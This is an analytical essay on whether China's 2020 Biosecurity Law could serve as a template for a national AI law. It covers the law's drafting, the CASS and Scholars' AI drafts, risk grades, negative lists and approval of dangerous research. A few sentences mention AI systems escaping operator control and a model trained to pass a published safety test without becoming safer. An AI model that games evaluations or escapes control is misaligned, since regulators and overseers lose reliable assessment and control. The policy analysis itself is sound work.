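# China's 2020 Biosecurity Law as a model for AI safety legislation

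## What the Biosecurity Law covers and where China's AI law stands

China's Biosecurity Law (生物安全法) is the national statute on epidemics, biotechnology research, pathogen laboratories, genetic resources and biological weapons. The legislature adopted it on 17 October 2020, and it has been in force since 15 April 2021. China has no equivalent national statute for artificial intelligence. The government is preparing a comprehensive AI law, and several groups of scholars have written their own drafts, which have no official status.

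The Biosecurity Law is relevant to drafting an AI law because its drafters faced a similar problem. Biotechnology produces medicines and crops, but some of the same techniques could help someone start an epidemic. Gao Hucheng, who chaired the legislature's environment committee, gave this as one of the main reasons for legislating when he presented the first draft in October 2019. He argued that the technology brings both progress and threats, so the law should set limits on it and also promote its "healthy development". His speech appears with the official text in the gazette edition of the law, the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国生物安全法* (2020). China's legislative plans now use the same phrase to describe the AI project. The phrase is common in Chinese lawmaking, so it is not evidence of borrowing, but the two tasks are similar.

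### From first draft to the 2024 amendment

Proposals for a biosecurity law predate COVID-19. Gao counted five motions for such a law, from 154 deputies, under the previous National People's Congress (NPC, the national legislature), and seven more from 214 deputies in the first two sessions of the next one. The bill still began as a low priority. NPC Observer's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, a page on a site that tracks Chinese legislation, lists it in Category III of the five-year legislative plan, the class for projects that need further study. Gao's committee approved a 75-article draft in September 2019. The NPC Standing Committee, the smaller body that passes most Chinese laws, gave it a first reading on 21 October.

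On 14 February 2020, three weeks after the lockdown of Wuhan, Xi Jinping told a Party commission on reform that China should bring biosecurity into its national security system and pass the law as soon as possible. China Justice Observer's *Biosecurity Law of China (2020)* translates the passage and reports that the government sped up the legislation after the COVID-19 outbreak. The Chinese text, which Sichuan University reprints in a collection on the subject, is starker than the English extract because in it Xi calls biosecurity one of the major threats to the survival and development of all humanity.

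The second draft, in April 2020, reflected the speech and the outbreak. The legislature's Constitution and Law Committee added a clause on Party leadership, gathered the provisions on risk prevention into a chapter near the front, and strengthened disease monitoring in response to the failures that COVID-19 had exposed. It also tightened the rules on biotechnology research and laboratories. The Standing Committee passed the third draft, with late changes, four days short of a year after the first reading. The pandemic therefore sped up and reshaped an existing bill.

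The Biosecurity Law has been amended once, on 26 April 2024, and the changes were narrow. *Decision of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress*, an entry in the UN Environment Programme's legal database, lists changes to Articles 54, 56, 57 and 80. All four concern human genetic resources (human tissue and the genetic data derived from it) and had named the science ministry as the responsible authority. A government reorganisation in 2023 moved that work to the National Health Commission. In *《人类遗传资源管理条例》再次修订*, a note on the matching change to the State Council's regulation, the lawyers Gu, You and colleagues (2024) had predicted that the law would be amended too.

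In a later, larger round of revision on 6 November 2026, the NPC Standing Committee amended fifteen statutes, including those on emergency response and animal epidemics, but did not change the Biosecurity Law (*全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于修改《中华人民共和国突发事件应对法》等十五部法律的决定*, 2026).

### What the 88 articles contain

| Chapter | Articles | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| I. General provisions | 1–9 | Purpose, definition, principles, Party leadership |
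| II. Risk prevention and control system | 10–26 | Coordination among ministries, monitoring, lists, standards, security review, emergency response, inspection |
| III. Epidemics | 27–33 | Human, animal and plant disease; resistance to antimicrobial drugs |
| IV. Biotechnology research, development and application | 34–41 | Prohibited work, risk grades, approval or record-filing, ethics |
| V. Pathogen laboratories | 42–52 | Laboratory grades, permission for experiments, waste, physical security |
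| VI. Human genetic and biological resources | 53–60 | State sovereignty over these resources, limits on foreign access, invasive species |
| VII. Bioterrorism and biological weapons | 61–65 | Ban on weapons, lists of dangerous organisms and equipment, recovery after an attack |
| VIII. Capacity building | 66–71 | Budgets, research, stockpiles, training |
| IX. Legal liability | 72–84 | Penalties, with links to criminal and civil law |
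| X. Supplementary provisions | 85–88 | Definitions, state secrets, armed forces, start date |

Article 2 lists the activities the law covers, roughly following Chapters III to VII, and adds a catch-all for other activities "related to biosecurity". The law is broad enough to cover a hospital's use of antibiotics, the release of a foreign fish and a weapons programme. Article 87 makes a large exception for the armed forces, whose biosecurity activities fall under separate rules that the Central Military Commission writes in line with the law's principles.

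Chapter II sets out how these fields are coordinated. Gao explained to the NPC Standing Committee that the fields were too many and too independent of one another for uniform management. The draft therefore kept "management by separate departments under a coordination mechanism" and pooled only what the fields had in common, such as monitoring, standards and expert advice. The final *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), published by China Daily in the NPC's English translation, has the central leading body for national security decide strategy and establish the coordination mechanism. The ministries for health, agriculture, science and foreign affairs belong to the mechanism, along with military bodies. Each ministry remains responsible for its own field, and the law creates no single biosecurity regulator.

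The definition of biosecurity, also in Article 2, describes a condition of the country. China has biosecurity when four things hold:

- it can prevent and respond to threats from dangerous biological agents and related factors;
- its biotechnology can develop in a stable and healthy way;
- people's lives and health, and ecosystems, are relatively free from danger and threat;
- the biological field has the capacity to safeguard national security and to keep developing.

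The second item in the definition is unusual because it makes technological progress part of security, rather than the separate interest one might expect to weigh against it. On a literal reading, a country that stopped an epidemic with a rule that badly damaged its biotechnology industry would still not have achieved biosecurity. An AI law that borrowed this definition would likewise make progress in AI part of AI security.

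The more common complaint is vagueness. During the readings, some lawmakers and members of the public objected that an earlier wording was abstract and academic, and the committee rewrote it. Dong (2021) still found the concept's boundaries unclear and gave this as one reason China had no full set of indicators for measuring biosecurity. Dong proposed limiting the term to biological risks that threaten national security interests, public health or the environment. This definition is still broad, but it gives officials some basis for deciding that a matter falls outside it.

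### Safety, security and the holistic view

The law is broad partly because the Chinese term 生物安全 covers both biosafety, which is protection against accidents, and biosecurity, which is protection against deliberate misuse. English uses separate words for the two. Article 49, for example, requires high-grade laboratories to guard against the leak, loss, theft and robbery of dangerous pathogens. In English, a leak would be a biosafety failure and a robbery a biosecurity failure, but the article covers both in a single sentence.

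Translators have to choose between "biosecurity" and "biosafety", and the NPC's own translators chose "Biosecurity". A machine translation of the amended text on a US government site for clinical research is titled *Biosafety Law of the People's Republic of China* (NPC Standing Committee, 2020), but it switches between the two words from one article to the next. The Asia Centre for Health Security (Asia CHS) compares the law's definition with those of three international organisations, which also differ from one another. The World Health Organization and the OECD use "biosecurity" mainly for keeping pathogens from theft, loss and misuse, while the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization extends it to food safety, pests and invasive species. The Chinese term 人工智能安全 is similarly ambiguous and can mean AI safety or AI security, so Chinese plans reported in English as rules on "AI security" may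 concern model failures, hackers or both.

The rest of the law's breadth comes from doctrine. Article 3 makes biosecurity an important part of national security and requires the state to follow the holistic view of national security (总体国家安全观). Xi set out this doctrine on 15 April 2014, seven years to the day before the law took effect. It extends national security well beyond defence and policing, to fields such as biology, data and AI, and calls for the state to plan for development and security together. Asia CHS says biology formally became part of the doctrine in 2014. But in February 2020 Xi was still calling for biosecurity to be brought into the national security system, so its inclusion was probably incomplete until the law.

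Officials now classify the Biosecurity Law as a national security law. A 2022 public education handbook from the industry ministry (MIIT), *全民国家安全教育法治宣传手册*, prints it in a set of fifteen laws that includes those on nuclear safety, cybersecurity, data security and counter-espionage. An AI law could easily join that set. Its drafters might then write provisions much like the Biosecurity Law's simply because they started from the same national security doctrine, so similarities between the two laws would be weak evidence that the AI law was modeled on the earlier one.

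### The official timetable for AI

Two plans dated 11 May 2026, quoted in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), set out China's current approach to AI legislation. In its plan, the State Council calls for faster work on "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. It also calls for separate legislation on common elements such as data, computing power and algorithms, and on important uses of AI. In a looser plan, the NPC Standing Committee tells the bodies concerned to press on with research and drafting, and leaves deliberation to be arranged as circumstances allow.

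Officials have repeated the promise since. TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* reports that Jiang Yi, spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning commission), promised on 31 July to speed up the legislative process for an AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that his colleague Wang Ruomeng said on 3 November that the government would accelerate "basic, comprehensive" legislation to form the main structure of AI law. Work would also continue on data, computing power, algorithms and particular uses, and on safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin adds that China still has no unified national statute on AI.

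Three days later, the NPC Standing Committee closed a session without adopting a national AI law. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that the committee passed laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, and that its only measure on AI was to ratify the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

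Wang's adjectives for the AI law were used earlier for the Biosecurity Law. In 2019 Gao described the future Biosecurity Law as basic, systematic, comprehensive and overarching, and the planning commission's phrase for the AI law, 基础性综合性 ("basic and comprehensive"), repeats two of those terms. Caixin's report of the statement doesn't mention the Biosecurity Law, but the wording suggests that officials want the same kind of statute, one that sits above more specific rules.

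### Sector rules first, or a framework

Whether China should write such a statute soon is disputed. Zhi Zhenfeng, a research fellow at the Institute of Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in the Legal Daily interview that China should first legislate field by field and pass a unified AI law when conditions are ripe. He gave three reasons. First, small, quick rules have already dealt with concrete problems such as the abuse of facial recognition. Second, AI serves such different industries that rules for each can be more exact, whereas a general law that tries to cover everything may end up as empty principles. Third, court cases, local laws and pilot schemes will provide experience for a national law to draw on.

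Local experiments with AI legislation are under way. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state news magazine Liaowang, presents them as exploratory work for more forward-looking national rules on AI safety.

Zhi thinks lawmakers would need to understand how AI develops, how industries use it, and how the existing rules and supervision work before the time is right for an AI law. For the next three to five years, he would rather see China settle data rights and liability, and raise the current rules on algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment from ministry level to a higher legal rank.

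The Biosecurity Law is a broad framework, but its history is closer to Zhi's sequence than its breadth suggests, because sector rules came first. Gao told the Standing Committee in 2019 that China already had several laws, a number of State Council regulations and many ministry rules on biological risks, and that these had provided the experience for a general statute. Asia CHS likewise describes the law as a way to unify a fragmented set of rules.

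The two cases differ more over what a framework is for. Zhi regards generality as a defect, but the Biosecurity Law's drafters accepted it so that one statute could span so many fields. When members of the Standing Committee asked for fuller provisions in October 2020, the Constitution and Law Committee replied that this was a foundational law, concerned with institutions and basic systems, and that special laws and regulations could supply some of the detail. A law with few details can still settle who makes decisions when a risk crosses ministry boundaries, which a collection of sector rules does badly.

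Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, leaned towards this view in the same interview. He wanted the effort to go into a top-level framework that assigns decision-making powers and sets procedures. Chapter II of the Biosecurity Law does much the same, although neither he nor Zhi mentioned that law.

The analogy is weaker for the rules beneath the framework law. The Biosecurity Law builds on older rules about infectious disease, laboratories and genetically modified organisms, which already regulated the dangerous activities. The AI rules that Zhi listed cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, and they mainly govern services that reach the public. An AI framework law would therefore have many existing rules to coordinate on content and consumer protection, but few on catastrophic risks such as an engineered epidemic or the loss of human control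 over AI. Its drafters would have to write new rules for those risks, either in the law itself or alongside it.

Zhi expected three to five years of work on particular fields, but the planning commission now proposes to pursue the sector rules and the comprehensive law together, which may leave less time than he wanted.

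## How Chinese scholars and draft AI laws use the Biosecurity Law

The main Chinese proposals for an AI law take the EU's AI Act and China's own data laws as their reference points. None of the four texts checked in full mentions the Biosecurity Law. These texts are version 1.0 of the Model Law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), the Scholars' Draft of 2024, a 2024 symposium in which drafters of both proposals explained their choices, and a 2024 article by Xu Wei and Zhang Limei. The term 生物安全 (biosecurity) does not occur in the three texts checked in Chinese, and the English translation of the Scholars' Draft has nothing on biosecurity.

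This finding doesn't cover any explanatory notes to the drafts, the later versions of the Model Law or the Zhejiang University draft of October 2026. The journal literature also goes well beyond two articles (Song Hualin's work on risk grading, for instance) and could easily contain a mention of the Biosecurity Law. Still, if the drafters had drawn on that law, they would probably have mentioned it in the symposium, where they explained which laws they had built on.

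### The expert drafts and their authors

In 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the State Council announced that it would work towards an AI law. That August, a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy, released its own draft, which came out of a CASS project on AI ethics review and regulation. The draft has 73 articles on the development, provision and use of AI. DigiChina, a Stanford University site about Chinese technology policy, describes the release in a forum, *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law*, and prints the Chinese text beside an English translation in *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023).

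The CASS group published version 1.1 of its model law on 7 September 2023, according to Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), and version 2.0 on 16 April 2024. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reports that the drafters of version 2.0 came from 20 academies and universities and included government advisers on AI legislation. These advisers can bring the draft to officials' attention, but their involvement does not give it official standing.

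Version 3.0 followed on 29 March 2025. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the organisation Concordia AI, names Zhou Hui of the CASS Institute of Law as the group's leader. The new version kept licensing for high-risk uses and added protection for whistleblowers, including people who report that a developer has distorted safety assessment results. Concordia AI found few other changes on safety. It calls the proposal influential but notes that the proposal is not a government draft.

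*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), usually called the Scholars' Draft, is a rival text of 96 articles by Zhang Linghan, Yang Jianjun, Cheng Ying, Zhao Jingwu, Han Xuzhi, Zheng Zhifeng and Xu Xiaoben. Cheng is an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute. The other six work at universities, five of them at schools of political science and law or of economics and law. The draft began to circulate on 16 March 2024 through a university's WeChat account. Its entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), lists it as proposed and not enacted.

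The newest draft comes from Zhejiang University, whose law school and three legal research institutes jointly issued version 1.0 in October 2026. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) introduces it with three everyday disputes: whether a company may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission, who is responsible for a language model's errors, and how the victim of a face-swapped video can collect evidence. Scholars told Caixin that the draft also responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. These problems of commerce and private rights have little to do with the epidemics and pathogen laboratories that the Biosecurity Law covers, and it is unclear whether any of the draft's articles use that law.

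### Borrowed wording

The fact that neither Model Law 1.0 nor the Scholars' Draft names the Biosecurity Law is fairly weak evidence that it didn't influence them. Chinese statutes seldom name the laws whose wording they reuse. Model Law 1.0 names only the Constitution, and the Scholars' Draft names only the Constitution, the Copyright Law and the Patent Law. Neither draft mentions the EU's AI Act or the Cybersecurity Law, although those laws clearly influenced the drafters.

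Some of the wording in both drafts resembles China's data laws. When the regulator lists the AI products that need a permit, Article 23 of the Model Law requires it to weigh their importance to economic and social development and the harm to the country, the public or individuals if someone attacks, tampers with, destroys or illegally obtains them. Article 21 of the Data Security Law, adopted in 2021, uses almost the same sentence to grade data. In the Scholars' Draft, the general article on fines closely follows the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, including the ceiling of 50 million yuan or five percent of the previous year's turnover.

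This borrowing affects substance as well as style. A test written for data is based on what happens when somebody attacks or steals an asset. That suits hospital records, but it fits badly with an AI system that causes harm while working exactly as its operator intends, or that escapes its operator's control. The Biosecurity Law grades biotechnology research by the harm the work itself could do, which is closer to the test an AI law would need for catastrophic risk. Zhang and colleagues partly fixed the problem in Article 61 of their draft, which keeps the language about importance and harm but drops the condition that someone must first attack the system.

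Some rules in the drafts do resemble the Biosecurity Law. The Scholars' Draft leaves military AI to the Central Military Commission, much as Article 87 of the Biosecurity Law does for the armed forces' biosecurity work. It also sets up a national coordination mechanism and leaves each ministry in charge of its own field. But the Data Security Law has both features too, so neither is evidence of borrowing from the Biosecurity Law in particular. Unlike the Scholars' Draft, Model Law 1.0 creates a National AI Office as the main regulator, an arrangement that the Biosecurity Law's drafters avoided.

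The Biosecurity Law and the Scholars' Draft differ more sharply on research. A whole chapter of the Biosecurity Law governs biotechnology research and development, because an experiment can be dangerous long before anyone sells a product. The Scholars' Draft exempts scientific research on AI altogether, along with free and open-source AI. A drafter working from the Biosecurity Law would probably have started by regulating research. The draft's single article on general-purpose AI requires developers to use value alignment (technical methods for making a system act on human values), assess safety regularly and report the results.

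### The laws that the drafters cite

The drafters' own writing about their work is better evidence. In May 2024 Beihang University's social science journal published a symposium, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Six of its eight authors were from the Scholars' Draft team, and the other two were Zhou Hui and Zhou Ruijue, a computer scientist at Beihang. The symposium discusses the purpose, structure and scope of an AI law and cites plenty of other legislation. The table lists its references alongside those in the two drafts and in Xu Wei and Zhang Limei's (2024) article *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径*, which compares the EU's approach with China's.

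| Text | Chinese laws named | Main foreign laws named |
|---|---|---|
| Model Law 1.0 | Constitution | None |
| Scholars' Draft | Constitution, Copyright Law, Patent Law | None |
| Beihang symposium | Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law, Personal Information Protection Law, Civil Code, Science and Technology Progress Law | EU AI Act, EU data protection regulation, 2023 US executive order on AI |
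| Xu and Zhang | Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law, Personal Information Protection Law | EU AI Act, EU data protection regulation |

Scholars in this literature build on the three digital laws. Yang Jianjun wrote in the symposium that an AI law must stay consistent with all three. He also defined the first task of AI safety as preventing attacks, interference, sabotage, illegal use and accidents that affect AI. That list comes almost word for word from the Cybersecurity Law's definition of cybersecurity, with AI replacing the network. Han Xuzhi used the Personal Information Protection Law to justify exempting people who use AI for personal or family matters. Xu and Zhang went further and described an AI law as an extension of the three laws that differs mainly in regulating algorithms in operation.

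Chinese scholars take ideas from the EU's AI Act but also treat it as a warning. Cheng Ying cited it in the symposium for the principle that most duties should fall on high-risk AI, so that the law can leave other companies alone. Han rejected the Act's focus on products that reach the market and wanted Chinese law to cover the whole chain from development to use, apart from pure research. Xu and Zhang spend about half their article describing and then criticising the Act. They like its use of risk levels but think the levels are too static. They argue that a self-driving car might deserve the high-risk label today and a lower one once the technology and the roads have improved.

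Later work has kept to similar comparisons. Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, argues for an AI law whose central aim is to build trust, and contrasts this with strict grading in the EU and looser regulation in the United States. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, look to self-driving cars and financial AI for domestic experience, where local experiments have grown into national standards. Both fields are sensible choices for ordinary commercial AI, but they offer little experience in controlling work whose worst outcome would be a national disaster.

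The drafters' view of AI's risks probably explains much of the Biosecurity Law's absence. Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue argued in the symposium that legal scholars already paid too much attention to prevention and too little to innovation. They wrote that even after more powerful systems such as Sora and Claude had appeared, the risks were settling into recognisable types and had not gone far beyond what legislators had imagined. Someone who holds that view has little reason to consult a statute on engineered pathogens. However, their judgement was based on the models of May 2024 and soon became outdated.

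Zhou Hui's contribution to the symposium came closest to discussing the Biosecurity Law, though it did not mention the law. He ended by hoping that AI legislation would help put into practice the holistic view of national security, the doctrine on which the Biosecurity Law rests.

### Existential risk and the choice of precedent

Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University in Shanghai, argues that the national security agenda must include existential risk and irreversible harm to society from AI. He made the argument in an essay published on 5 February 2025 in People's Tribune, a journal under the Party newspaper People's Daily. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, Lu divides the risks into defects in the technology, misuse and irresponsible deployment, and society's weak ability to respond. He also discusses automated cyberattacks and the danger of placing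 opaque AI systems inside nuclear command and control.

Lu proposes an institution to coordinate government, industry and research bodies and, in the newsletter's account, does not ask for a statute. The account includes no biosecurity precedent, although the Biosecurity Law would have been a natural one, since Xi Jinping's call for it in February 2020 rested on a similar argument. Lu mentions the US AI Safety Institute as a possible model for the institution. Two months later, in a talk to Alibaba, he said existential risk was more critical than national and military security, and that China and the US share an interest in keeping advanced AI away from irresponsible actors.

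The Chinese debate on AI also covers biosecurity as a field that AI could make more dangerous. In March 2025 researchers at a think tank under the science ministry warned that people could use AI to design toxins, optimise the spread of a pathogen or gather information for an attack. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that they recommended a list of dual-use technologies and the registration of institutions and staff who work with them. Biosecurity regulators use controls of this kind, and the proposal would apply them where AI and biology meet. The newsletter does not report that the researchers wanted the same controls for AI in general.

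Some scholars use nuclear power as an image of catastrophe, while others distrust the comparison. Weng Chunlu (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, builds his account of AI safety around the metaphor of a Chernobyl accident. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, argue that the nuclear analogy leads to two mistakes in thinking about the international governance of AI. First, classing both as disruptive technologies leads people to notice the similarities and overlook how differently the two work and cause harm. Second, borrowing the Cold War frame reduces the problem to China and the United States and leaves out other countries.

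The second mistake has little bearing on a domestic statute, and the first would also apply to biology. Pathogens and AI models can both spread by copying, so biology is a better comparison than uranium in at least one respect. But anyone who proposes the Biosecurity Law as a template still has to show that its specific controls suit software.

### The objection to over-securitisation

Some scholars would resist using the Biosecurity Law as a model if someone proposed it. Xu and Zhang warn against 泛安全化, or over-securitisation, which means treating so much of a field as a security matter that control crowds out everything else. They take the term from international relations. They argue that AI changes too fast for legislators to predict its risks precisely, and that legislators who respond by restricting everything will discourage companies from experimenting. China would then fall behind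 in a technology that its security partly depends on.

They support this by explaining why the EU chose differently. European citizens mostly use AI supplied by foreign companies, so strict rules protect European consumers and burden European developers relatively little. China has a large AI industry and is trying to catch up with the United States, so copying the EU's priorities would burden its developers much more for the same protection. Zhang Linghan made a similar point in the symposium with a phrase from a report of a meeting between Premier Li Qiang and German business leaders: the greatest insecurity is a failure to develop.

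The objection counts against the Biosecurity Law's breadth, because an equally broad AI law could bring shopping recommendations and chatbots under a security statute. Xu and Zhang worry about this kind of overreach in the EU's ban on manipulative AI, which, read strictly, might cover ordinary recommendation systems such as those of Douyin and Taobao. The Biosecurity Law's definition of security does include the healthy development of biotechnology, but a phrase in a definition would do little to protect a company facing a cautious regulator.

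The objection is much weaker against strict rules for a small number of dangerous activities. Xu and Zhang accept that lax regulation could lead to irreversible harm, and they want the law to set a clear minimum safety standard. They also recommend that the AI regulator tighten its standards as models become more capable. A legislator could follow that advice and borrow only the Biosecurity Law's controls on high-risk research, leaving most commercial AI under lighter rules.

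## Risk grades, lists and approval before dangerous work

The Biosecurity Law controls high-risk research mainly through Chapters IV and V, and the 2024 amendment did not change the relevant articles. Article 34 bans biotechnology work that may threaten public health or biodiversity. Article 36 sorts research and development into high, medium and low risk, according to the harm it could do to public health, industry, agriculture and the environment. The two articles overlap, since almost any high-risk experiment "may" threaten public health. The ministries for science, health and agriculture therefore have to distinguish banned work from work that is only high-risk in the standards and directories that Article 36 requires them to publish.

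Article 38, in China Daily's English text, allows only legal persons established in China to carry out high-risk and medium-risk research. This includes companies and universities but excludes private individuals and foreign firms without a Chinese entity. The organisation must either obtain approval or file a record, and the law leaves it to other rules to determine which requirement applies to each grade. For both grades, the organisation must assess the risk and prepare plans for preventing and handling an incident.

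The State Council's 2004 regulation on pathogen laboratories puts pathogens into four classes by infectiousness and harm, and grades laboratories separately. Under Article 45 of the Biosecurity Law, a laboratory may run only the experiments that its level of protection allows. Individuals may not set up a pathogen laboratory. For highly pathogenic organisms, Article 46 also requires the laboratory to get approval for the experiment from a provincial or national authority.

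High-level laboratories once needed a separate qualification certificate for this work. The State Council dropped the certificate in its 2018 revision of the regulation but kept the approval for each kind of experiment. An AI law could likewise require approval for each kind of dangerous work without licensing companies, because regulators can tell little from a company's licence about how dangerous its next model will be.

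The law also relies heavily on lists. Article 18 lets the State Council and its departments list materials, equipment, technologies and activities. Article 15 requires departments to assess the risks when they draw up or change a list that sets priorities for supervision. Article 39 requires buyers and importers of equipment or biological agents on the control lists to register and report the purchase, and it bars individuals from buying or holding these items.

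### The closest rules in the AI drafts

Model Law 1.0, the CASS draft, has the most similar system. Under Articles 23 and 24, in DigiChina's translation, the National AI Office keeps a negative list of AI products and services. Developers need a permit before starting research and development on anything listed, and providers need one before offering it to users. Providers of everything else file a record within ten working days of launch. The draft has no counterpart to the medium-risk grade, so the regulator may not learn of an unlisted project until it is on the market.

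The first permit condition in Article 25 of the Model Law, that the applicant be a legal person established in China, resembles Article 38 of the Biosecurity Law. This condition is common in Chinese licensing, so the resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing. Article 25 also requires a Chinese citizen in charge, specialist safety staff and suitable technical safeguards. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) and *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues) both keep the negative list.

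Zhang and colleagues chose lighter controls for the Scholars' Draft. Their strictest category, critical AI, includes foundation models (large models that other developers build on) above a certain level of computing, parameters and use. A provider has seven working days to register after officials notify it that its system is critical. Developers and providers must assess the system's risks at least once a year, and officials can run random tests. The department that receives the registration may ask for more materials, but the draft gives it no power to refuse the registration. Article 49 requires a licence only where another law or regulation requires one.

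China already uses a list for AI research ethics. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* reports that trial rules list high-risk activities that outside experts must review, including AI with highly autonomous decision-making and systems that can mobilise public opinion. The rules grew out of science policy. The August 2025 draft, in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), cites the Law on Progress of Science and Technology as part of its legal basis.

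China also controls technology exports through a list. In 2020 the government added recommendation algorithms to its catalogue of restricted technologies, which companies need a licence to export. But an export list controls only what leaves the country, so it would not stop a developer from training a dangerous model in China.

### Who should set the grades

Song Hualin, a law professor at Nankai University, wrote *论风险分级分类规制的法治化* (2025) about risk grading across Chinese regulation, including who should write such lists and grades. Song uses the Biosecurity Law's research grades as an example and mentions AI rules in passing, but doesn't propose the law as a model for AI.

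Song wants the legislature to set the framework, because a grade determines how far the state may restrict people's property and their freedom to do business. In Song's view, the statute should use fairly open terms and leave the detailed standards to ministries, since legislators lack technical expertise and detailed statutory rules would soon be out of date. Article 36 fits this pattern because it names the kinds of harm that matter and the ministries responsible, and leaves those ministries to define "degree of risk". Song cites detailed grading rules for food businesses and mines but none for Article 36, so it is unclear how far the ministries have defined the term.

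Deciding how much risk to accept is partly a question of values, so Song would not leave it to officials alone. The article classes setting risk grades as a major administrative decision, and Chinese rules call for expert review and public participation in such decisions. Model Law 1.0 requires the AI Office to publish its negative list but does not require it to consult anyone about the list. The Scholars' Draft does provide for an expert committee.

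Song's criteria for grading risk start with the severity and probability of the possible harm. Fixed features, such as the type of product and how widely people use it, mostly affect severity, while changeable ones, such as a company's staff, management and record of violations, mostly affect probability. Regulators can weight each factor. One Chinese scheme for underground mines gives 30 points to inherent risk, 30 to safety equipment, 25 to management and 15 to the quality of the workforce, plus 12 for positive incentives.

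A points system makes sense for mines, where better management makes accidents less likely. It would be a poor way to grade AI with catastrophic risks, because a developer's excellent procedures could offset a very dangerous capability in the total score. For such models, the worst plausible outcome should probably set a minimum risk grade that no management score could lower.

Song recognises that scoring may lead companies to concentrate on the items that are graded and neglect other risks. An AI developer could do this quite easily by training a model to pass a published safety test without making it much safer.

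### A pathogen and a model

Suppose a university laboratory wants to modify the Ebola virus, and a company plans to train a general-purpose model that may acquire dangerous biological knowledge.

The laboratory first identifies its project's risk grade, as Article 37 requires, using the ministries' standards. The virus itself is easy to classify. Tsinghua University's *表1. 病毒分类名录*, an undated list of viruses, puts Ebola in the most dangerous class and requires a laboratory at biosafety level 4, the highest, for growing it. A laboratory today would consult the National Health Commission's (2023) catalogue of human pathogens.

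Under the Model Law, the company must check whether its model is on the negative list. The list covers products and services, but a general-purpose model may have no settled use when training begins. The AI Office would therefore need to write an entry for models above some size or level of ability. Under the Scholars' Draft, officials decide whether the model is critical and notify the company.

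Next, the laboratory applies to the provincial or national health authority, which can refuse the experiment. The authority can look at the virus, the laboratory's level, and the risk assessment and plans that Article 38 requires. A level 2 laboratory could not grow the virus, no matter how good its plans were.

The company would apply to the AI Office with a safety assessment report and evidence about its staff, management systems and technical safeguards. After a preliminary check, the Office would have 45 days to decide, with a possible ten-day extension. It could refuse to let the company train the model, but would have to explain the refusal in writing. But the safety report, probably the most important evidence, would describe a model that doesn't exist yet. Under the Scholars' Draft, the company could go ahead with training, because registration and yearly assessment don't depend on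 prior approval.

The laboratory must also register any listed equipment or agents it buys, but Article 39 gives officials no express power to block a purchase by an organisation. Neither AI draft has a similar rule for advanced chips or rented computing power, although a large order for either is one of the few outward signs that a major training run is coming.

The risk may also change after work begins. If the modified virus spreads more easily than expected, Article 37 requires the laboratory to notice and respond, but doesn't explicitly require a new application. The Model Law is stricter, because its permits have a fixed scope and duration, and a developer must reapply when technical improvements, new uses or new users change the risk. The AI Office could then refuse permission for the next step. The Scholars' Draft requires a new risk assessment after significant changes to a product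 or service, but the company may do the assessment itself.

### Unknown abilities and copied weights

The health authority knows a good deal about Ebola before the experiment starts, but the AI Office would know much less about the model, because developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it after training. Zhang Xinyu's *人工智能负面清单管理模式的功能定位和实现路径* (2025) identifies a conflict between the uncertainty of AI's risks and the predictability that law needs. *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配*, a June 2026 essay in the Hong Kong journal *二十一世紀*, warns that a law built only around a list of risks may no longer fit the technology as its capabilities develop.

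The contrast with biology is real but easy to exaggerate, because a modified virus is also partly unknown, and an experiment may be intended to find out what a change does. The Biosecurity Law deals with some of this uncertainty by requiring the same approval for suspected highly pathogenic organisms as for confirmed ones. An AI law could likewise presume that a new model is dangerous if its predecessor was, until tests show otherwise.

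A computing threshold would give the regulator something to check in advance, since a developer knows roughly how much computing it plans to use. The Scholars' Draft outlines one but gives no number, and it adds scale of use as a criterion. If a model has to meet all the criteria, a newly trained model with no users would not count as critical, however capable it was. Any fixed number would also become outdated as developers learned to get more from the same amount of computing, and a small model specialised in biology could stay below it. A threshold is therefore better as a trigger for closer examination than as a measure of danger.

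Capability tests measure the danger more directly. The regulator could require tests for dangerous biological knowledge at set points during training and before each wider release. The yearly assessment in the Scholars' Draft would be too infrequent, because a company can train and release several models in a year. Tests can miss abilities that the testers fail to draw out, so the regulator should give more weight to a test that finds a dangerous ability than to one that finds none.

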